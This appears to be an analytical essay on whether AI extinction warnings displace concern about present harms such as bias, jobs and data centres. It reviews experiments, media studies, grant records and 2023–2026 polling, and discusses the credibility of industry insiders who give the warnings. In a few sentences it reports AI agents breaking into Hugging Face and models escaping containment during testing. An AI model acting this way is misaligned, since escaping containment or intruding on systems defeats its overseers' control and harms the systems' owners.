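Ratings can also fail to show a change in priorities. Someone can rate both dangers an eight and still want the government to deal with only one. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and to say whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they judged the distraction claim by the three ratings.

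Their experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction once does not consistently make people care less about present harms, but they cannot show what months of coverage would do. By February 2024, the control group had also lived through almost a year of public extinction warnings. If those warnings had already reduced concern about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

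The experiments also did not study editors, legislators or foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence that fear of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but says it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Space in the news

The distraction claim is most plausible for news coverage, because the pandemic studies found that attention to climate change fell even where worry about it did not. But extinction could have crowded out much coverage of present harms only if it received a lot of coverage itself, and in the first two years after ChatGPT's release it did not.

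*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2 percent, or about 1,200 articles, mentioned existential risks, so even if each had replaced an article about a present harm, the loss would have been small. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8 percent).

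These figures are approximate. An AI model sorted the harms into categories, and it put about 15 percent of the 1,060 that people had also labelled in a clearly wrong category. The researchers also had to leave out most paywalled articles. An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in which extinction dominated, such as those after the statement of May 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a related study of six countries by the same team, used different categories and again found that outlets emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks.

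News coverage of AI risks was also growing. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) examines 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. The share containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis" rose about 25-fold, from 0.31 percent to 7.70 percent. Some of these articles use the two terms in unrelated ways, so the shares overstate the level of coverage, but it clearly grew. An editor with a growing AI section can add a story about extinction without dropping one about jobs.

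The same study sorted the recurring topics of these articles into seven kinds of risk. The category that includes AI escaping human control received no weight, while the biggest peaks in socioeconomic and environmental coverage, in 2024 and 2025, were about data centres' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions, and the few permanent jobs they create. The method is coarse because it matched only the most common words in each topic to a definition, so the newspaper may have covered a subject that received no weight. For example, it ran an article about one of AI's "godfathers" and the danger of human extinction. Discrimination also received no weight, so critics who think newspapers neglect biased algorithms may be right. But in this newspaper, coverage of data centres is more likely than coverage of extinction to have taken space from bias.

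Both counts end before September 2026, when extinction warnings reached their largest audience. If those warnings have ever displaced news coverage of other AI harms, they probably did so that month, so a count of that month's coverage would be the most useful new evidence on this version of the claim.

### Legislators and funders in 2023

The evidence about legislators' time and money is mostly historical. Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported", relying partly on a review that Grunewald wrote in late 2023, about six months after the extinction statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, but the review was the first serious attempt to check the claim against records.

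President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which suggests that fear of extinction had not taken over politics by then. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one, however, so these bills are better evidence of what interested members of Congress than of what Congress was likely to do.

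Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already handling harms in those areas. That is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work, but the summit gave most of its limited sessions to one side's concerns.

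Funders did not seem to be abandoning groups that worked on present harms. The table shows grants that two large American foundations repeated after the debate took off. Each yearly amount is the grant total divided by the grant's length in years.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Yearly amount, 2021 | Yearly amount, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 | $443,000 |
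| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. But some grants were not renewed. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million for two years in 2021, and Grunewald listed no follow-up grant. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 grants before the warnings. Nobody knows whether the increases would have been larger without the warnings. A better test would follow the same foundations and recipients through to 2026.

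Grunewald also looked at public attention and found that five prominent critics of AI's present harms, including Emily Bender, attracted about as much interest on Google during and after the warnings as before, or more. Grunewald then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, controlling for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates are valid only if no hidden factor influenced both sets of searches, and Grunewald acknowledged that some probably did.

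The review persuaded some readers that warnings about extinction were not distracting from present harms in 2023. It provides little evidence about 2026, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and the warnings have since reached a far larger audience.

### Why worries about AI may reinforce each other

Arvind Narayanan co-wrote one of the best-known replies to the extinction statement. After Hoes and Gilardi published their paper in April 2025, he said publicly that the distraction argument had been wrong and that he had changed his mind about it more than a year earlier. He also thought the two camps had often helped each other politically, starting with Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

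There are good reasons to expect fear of extinction and concern about present harms to go together. The two worries share a cause, so someone who learns that companies cannot fully control their models has a reason to distrust those companies' hiring software too. Swoboda and colleagues add that existential risk is so broad that thinking about it leads people to consider many routes to disaster, some of which begin with present problems. Disinformation, for example, is a harm in itself and could also weaken a society's ability to respond to a larger crisis.

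Early results from Sisco and colleagues showed that when newspapers and Twitter users gave more attention to Covid-19, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging. Extinction and job losses from AI are related in a similar way. On this evidence, a surge in stories about AI extinction risk is more likely to crowd out subjects unrelated to AI than stories about AI and jobs. Climate campaigners may therefore have more reason to complain about distraction than campaigners against facial recognition do.

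Worries that reinforce each other can still compete for money and legislators' time, and their remedies do not always overlap. A halt to more powerful models would also serve some present-harm campaigns by giving workers and schools more time to adapt, but correcting a biased hiring program would do almost nothing to prevent a later model from escaping control. People who fear extinction might therefore lose more from a public that cares only about present harms than present-harm campaigners would from a public that cares only about extinction.

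### Displacement in the other direction

Researchers have paid much less attention to whether concern about present harms crowds out concern about extinction. This possibility worries Leicht and others, who fear that popular campaigns will neglect the gravest danger. Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not settle the question. Even if extinction headlines leave concern about bias intact, headlines about bias could still make extinction seem like a fantasy.

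Hoes and Gilardi's data could also show whether reading about immediate harms affects concern about existential risks, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated both kinds of risk. Their article plots the ratings of all the groups in the third experiment but discusses only the effects of the existential headlines. They have published their data and code, so other researchers could test this without recruiting new participants.

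The closest result so far comes from Social Change Lab's British trial, in which reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This suggests that attention to present harms reinforces concern about extinction. But war involves mass death, so reading about it may make people think of extinction more readily than reading about data centres or chatbots for teenagers would.

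Neither experiment required participants to trade one danger off against another. Researchers could require such a trade-off by asking participants to divide ten days of parliamentary hearings, or a fixed budget, among several dangers from AI. If they first sent one group several weeks of news about data centres and another several weeks of news about extinction, they could test whether news about either danger reduces the share people give to the other. This exposure would also be closer to what the public gets.

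## What a month of extinction warnings did to public opinion

In most experiments, people read one warning about AI and answer questions a few minutes later, but in September 2026 Americans heard warnings for weeks from people who build the technology. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

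The month of warnings tested catastrophe framing on a national scale, but without a control group. Opinion could also have shifted because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and President Trump was arguing that a slowdown would help China. A single poll from late September cannot show whether the warnings or these other events changed anyone's mind. A more useful measure is the change in answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster shortly before and after the warnings.

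### Unease that was already growing

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asks Americans whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 percent said more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 percent said so. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the two-point fall means little. A big rise would have been visible, but there wasn't one. Someone can find AI useful at work and still fear what it may become, so this result is less odd than it sounds.

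Most of the decline in public opinion of AI happened before the warnings. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. In May 2026, four months before the warnings, a Gallup (2026) survey found that attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement. They worsened most among young adults, including on how AI would affect jobs.

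The Pew Research Center has asked a similar question for longer. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, when the warnings were recent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent had already said the same in May, so the September result can't simply be credited to Coxon and Amodei.

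The two figures also do not show that concern fell over the summer. YouGov's May poll drew on a panel that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC used a panel designed to represent the population. Roser excluded all open panels from his comparison because they can be badly misleading. On one such panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

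### How many people fear extinction

Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, which headlines combined as 73 percent. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore reports that 17 percent were almost certain it could, while 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

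These are large majorities, but the questions are easy to agree with. People can agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking it likely. Their level of concern doesn't show how likely they think it is, either. One person may be very concerned about a 1 percent chance because the outcome would be so terrible, while another thinks the chance is 20 percent and tries not to dwell on it. Neither poll supports Landymore's headline, since people can believe something has a moderate chance of happening without being terrified of it.

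Wording also had large effects in 2023. In one YouGov survey, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities found in the same year that only 22 percent thought extinction from AI within fifty years was at least moderately likely. The two results differed by 22 points, although no month of warnings separated the surveys.

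The longest series comes from a narrower question about how concerned people are that AI might "cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) asked it of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and YouGov (2023) repeated it with 1,989 adults that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. The September figures, which divide people by ideology, are from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

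| Date | Danger named | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI | 46% |
| November 2023 | AI | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | AI | 36% |
| March 2026 | "A technology" | 41% |
| September 2026 | AI | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement between the first two surveys. Six months later, concern was slightly lower than before, and a year after that it was lower still. The statement may have raised concern for a few weeks, but any effect had gone by YouGov's next survey. The effect of the 2026 warnings could also fade, and polls from September and October are too early to show whether it will.

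Concern probably did rise during 2026. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so the 41 percent in March should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone would have been. By September, both liberals and conservatives were above it. But people don't always answer so logically, and AI may be easier to picture than an unnamed technology. The increase could also date from the Hugging Face incident in July. YouGov published its September figures around the middle of the month, so it may have done some or all of its interviews before Coxon resigned.

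Question wording may also explain a discrepancy in the figures for earlier years. Trippenbach and colleagues stated in 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had held near 60 percent, which seems to conflict with a reported fall from 67 percent to 36 percent. The lower figure matches the share who worried about the end of the human race in late 2024. More people would probably worry about losing control of AI than about extinction, because people could lose control and survive. If the 67 percent came from a question about control and the 36 percent from the one about extinction, concern could have held steady while the figures appeared to fall. This is a guess based on one matching figure, and it would be wrong if a single pollster had asked the same question both times.

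YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* on 18 September, at the end of a week of warnings. But concern was already high in December 2025, when 75 percent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

### Which dangers people have in mind

The September warnings were largely about AI that escapes human control. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the message tests in which weapons and warfare did better than extinction. Some of the majority may have had future catastrophes in mind rather than present harms, because their answer also covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen.

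Concern about work also persisted alongside fear of losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was people losing jobs, including his own to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. His holding both worries fits the results of the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

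Worry about jobs had been growing alongside worry about catastrophe. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published this a week after Coxon resigned, so nearly all of that year came before the warnings. In May, 65 percent of the 2,064 adults surveyed by CBS News (2026) already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. This result can't serve as a baseline for CBS's September question about AI acting on its own, but it shows how widespread the fear of job losses already was.

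People agreed much less about what to do. Politico found that 48 percent thought AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. Evidently, many people who choose a pause over carrying on would prefer something milder if pollsters offered it. ControlAI and MIRI, which want more than a pause, cannot count all of Politico's 48 percent as supporters.

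### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals and conservatives have diverged. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives.

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans before the September warnings began, so the warnings cannot have created this division. Pew found in June that 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. It published its analysis on 16 September, in the middle of the warnings, so the findings are easy to mistake for a reaction to them. In March, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that they feared a technology would end the human race.

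The size of the gap depends on the question, as the next table shows. The figures on whether AI's risks are "very serious" come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Question | Pollster and date | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, March | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
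| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, September | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
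| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Democrats about 75% | Republicans about 50% | about 25 |

The gaps are larger in September, but the questions and groups differ. Liberals are a narrower group than Democrats and usually hold more uniform views, so the gap between liberals and conservatives will tend to be wider than the gap between the parties. Pew would have to repeat its June question to find out whether the warnings widened the division.

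Trump voters were nearly as likely as Harris voters to say that AI could destroy humanity, but the two groups were much further apart on whether AI was developing too fast. One possible reason is that the president opposes slowing down, so people's answers about speed also reflect what they think of him. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to tell AP-NORC that economic growth and competition with China were important. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups believed that AI is very dangerous but thought it would be worse for China to build it first.

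After three years of extinction warnings, conservatives were no less concerned about AI than they were in 2023, even though many of the warnings came from people they have little reason to like. In Politico's figures, 44 percent of Trump voters supported a pause, while 40 percent wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Among Harris voters, the split was 58 to 28. It therefore looks possible for campaigners to build a coalition that includes conservatives, although this would be easier if they focused on the danger of AI rather than the speed of its development.

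### Agreement without salience

Asking people how concerned they are about AI prompts them to think about it. Such questions measure agreement, which had little room to rise after the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent of Americans thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In early October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

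Salience, which pollsters measure by asking people which issues matter most, is harder to move. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years before the warnings. A few weeks after them, in early October, its importance reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of the month, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

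Polling at the midterm elections on 3 November showed the same pattern. About 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for healthcare, immigration, the war, AI and everything else combined. Voters in NBC's exit polls were also most concerned about economic issues (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

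These rankings show that AI did not become a top issue for voters, but they don't rule out a smaller rise. If the share of voters who ranked AI first had grown from 1 percent to 5 percent, it would still have been far from the top of any list. That increase would matter a great deal to a campaign that needs volunteers and phone calls, but hardly at all to a candidate seeking a majority.

The lists may also understate concern about present harms. A bookkeeper who fears being replaced by software will probably tell a pollster that the economy is the most important issue, and so will a family whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data centre. Someone who fears extinction has no familiar category like that to choose. The low ranking of AI is therefore better evidence that few people based their vote on extinction than that few based it on any AI issue.

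Data centres are the present harm that came closest to being an election issue. Ortutay and Sanders noted in October that the issue was prominent in major races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community. This too measures agreement, because a voter can oppose a data centre and choose a candidate for other reasons. But a candidate can promise to stop a particular data centre, and opponents can hold the winner to that promise, which is much harder to make about extinction.

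Voters who feared AI also had no obvious party to support, even if they ranked it first among issues. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. Theusch told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that people who feel this way will not act.

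Before the warnings, the political analysts Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs had discussed with The Argument, an American magazine, what might make AI matter more to voters. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. Jain compared the subject to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The September warnings were predictions, and voters who believed them could still put everyday costs such as petrol and groceries first.

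## How a framing gains or loses trust

The people who heard Coxon's warning had heard others and will hear more, and each warning affects how much they believe the next. Campaigners can lose trust by predicting a disaster that doesn't happen, by relying on messengers who seem to have something to sell, or by appearing to hide the real reason for a campaign.

### Warnings that do not come true

In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less. Tornado warnings offer a test outside the laboratory, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms and people may die if they ignore a real one.

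Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a storm that had prompted a warning. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. People's behaviour tracked the actual false-alarm rate even though their impressions did not. Where a county's rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39 percent lower. Trainor and colleagues urged caution because they knew of no earlier study that had found this direct link.

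A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where an average of about 87 percent of tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice false alarms and also take warnings seriously. But the paper also cites research showing that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. The evidence is mixed, and any effect seems too weak to make people ignore warnings altogether.

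Trust also affects how people remember false alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the true rate. Many also distinguished between a careless warning and a reasonable one that came to nothing. Failing to warn people can reduce trust too. Lim and colleagues mention a study in which missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did.

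People in Alabama have seen tornadoes arrive as predicted, but anyone still alive to check a forecast of human extinction will find that it was wrong. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) make this point in *Apocalypse now?* about catastrophic climate forecasts, which people can observe only when they fail. They found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. They also warn that scientists who present a united front can make a catastrophe seem more serious while undermining their own credibility. This could happen if every expert gives the same date and it passes without a catastrophe, because the public would then have no reason to trust any of them over the others.

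AI campaigners are also tempted to leave out the uncertainty. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In 2031, opponents will quote the date and may leave out "could". Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance within a decade is safer, because it implies that humanity may well survive.

A simple calculation shows how much safer. Suppose a listener is undecided between two views: that a forecaster's estimate is right, and that there is no danger at all. If *t* is the listener's initial confidence in the forecaster and *p* is the forecast probability of extinction within ten years, then after ten years without a catastrophe:

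confidence = t(1 − p) ÷ [t(1 − p) + (1 − t)]

The table starts from a confidence of 50 percent.

| Forecast chance of extinction within ten years | Confidence in the forecaster after ten safe years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% |

If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance should lose almost no credibility, while one who said 99 percent should lose nearly all of it. But many listeners will hear "AI may kill everyone within ten years" whichever number comes with it, and they have heard similar warnings before. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, lists some earlier warnings of disasters that never came, including those about the Y2K computer bug and black holes created by the Large Hadron Collider. Phillips adds that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real.

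Y2K also shows how a warning can seem false because it worked. Programmers spent years fixing the bug, and many people then concluded that there had never been a problem. If governments slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, people may likewise conclude that the campaigners who asked for the slowdown were wrong about the danger.

Advocates who warn of future catastrophe can help keep the public's trust by also making predictions that people can check sooner. AI could escape its developers' control without causing extinction, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test. According to Phillips, Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped containment during testing. Someone who had predicted such escapes could now point to them as evidence that the prediction was right.

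### Company leaders as messengers

Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Conservatives in Engagious' July dial test were unmoved by those leaders' warnings. Critics suspect that the leaders give these warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from the harm those products already do, or to invite regulations that only large companies can afford to meet.

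In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the September warnings suspicious. They came when opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms. Lennard declined to guess what the executives believe, but argued that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms.

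Richard Seymour made the advertising charge two days later in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the term "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors also take a warning about it as a sign that it is worth a fortune. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. In his account, their fear is the justification for the business: if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

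Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, rejected all three motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

It is very unlikely that AI companies invented the fear of AI catastrophe. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio is an academic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a company can evidently raise money without predicting doom.

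But the people who share it are less independent than readers might assume from their number. Several of Alexander's examples used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* with him. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, notes that nearly the whole AI safety community overlaps with the Rationalists, a movement devoted to clear reasoning that Yudkowsky helped to found. People who learned an argument from the same few writers don't confirm it independently. Phillips cites sources outside this group, such as the governor of the Bank of England and Britain's AI Security Institute. They are harder to accuse of selling AI, though the governor has warned about threats to the banking system, which is a much smaller claim than extinction.

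Alexander also argues convincingly that Dario Amodei has been worried about AI for a long time. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while working outside the technology industry. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei talked publicly about getting AI developers to cooperate instead of racing, and hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to the company's executives. That is close to what Amodei asked for in September 2026. However, the adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money. This story supports Amodei's sincerity, but it also gives a reason to doubt that every executive shares it.

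Seymour already accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, so their sincerity doesn't answer Seymour's criticism. It also doesn't show that the fear is justified. Karpf thinks the insiders mean what they say but that their belief isn't a reason for anyone else to share it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) traces the fear to an ideology, arguing that the field's founders wanted superintelligence to bring about a utopia of digital posthumans and worried mainly about missing that utopia. If any of these accounts is right, the leaders could be honest and still give the public a distorted picture.

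Whether the warnings would be a foolish plot depends on their supposed aim. As a pitch to investors, they did badly at first. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days that followed, although a few days of share prices are weak evidence about the long run. As a distraction, the warnings failed, because opposition to data centres was still strong in November.

The charge about regulation is the hardest to dismiss. An agreed slowdown among the leading companies could protect them from competitors, and strict safety rules cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost OpenAI. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) contends that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the researcher Richard Ngo complained that people who want regulation to prevent extinction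 have hardly considered how companies might capture it. But the warnings also helped Sanders and Casar, whose bill would forbid Anthropic and OpenAI to build the technology they are racing to develop. A company that wanted mild, protective rules took a large risk by telling legislators that its product could end the world.

Alexander is therefore probably right that there is no plot, but companies can benefit from a warning even if nobody planned it for that purpose. Lennard can still object that the warning is convenient for them, but this is a weak objection because a convenient claim can be true. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, themselves fierce critics of the industry, argue that calling AI doomerism advertising, or AI itself a scam, doesn't explain what is going on.

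### The cost of speaking

Insiders who sincerely warn about AI also have a credibility problem because they keep building it. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport was stunned that employees of an American company would describe their product as a possible cause of extinction and show no interest in stopping. To an ordinary listener, either they don't believe their own warning or they are behaving monstrously, and neither conclusion makes them good messengers.

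Insiders disagree about what to do. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discussed a policy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this policy, anyone who thinks their AI company is recklessly endangering the world would resign at once and explain why to the media and governments. Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants careful companies to keep the option of getting ahead and using their lead to make AI safer. Buterin replies that this is a more polite version of the race that less scrupulous developers are running.

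Resigning helps a speaker gain trust. A warning is easier to believe when it costs the speaker money, since a person who only wanted money would have kept quiet. By Alexander's account, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Hubinger stayed, so listeners have more reason to wonder about his motives, though he may know more about Anthropic's latest models than someone who has left.

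Coxon's resignation involved personal sacrifice, but it didn't satisfy everyone. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* remarked that Coxon had appeared "out of nowhere" and was suddenly all over the news. Torres, from a very different political position, alleged that the publicity was coordinated. It may have been, but campaigns hire publicists for true stories as well as false ones. The attacks may have had help too. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that warnings about AI are a paid "psyop". Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the warnings and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. When each side can question the other's funding, campaigners do best to disclose their own.

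### Whether leading with jobs is honest

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs can be accused of bait and switch. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI says such caution is usually a mistake and urges people, even those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about the dangers "loudly and often". He argues mainly that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so a speaker who treats extinction as a serious and sensible concern is more likely to get a serious hearing than one who seems embarrassed to mention it. This argument rests on his own experience of such conversations. Speakers can also overdo it, because a person who has never heard the argument for extinction risk may resent being told that it is obvious.

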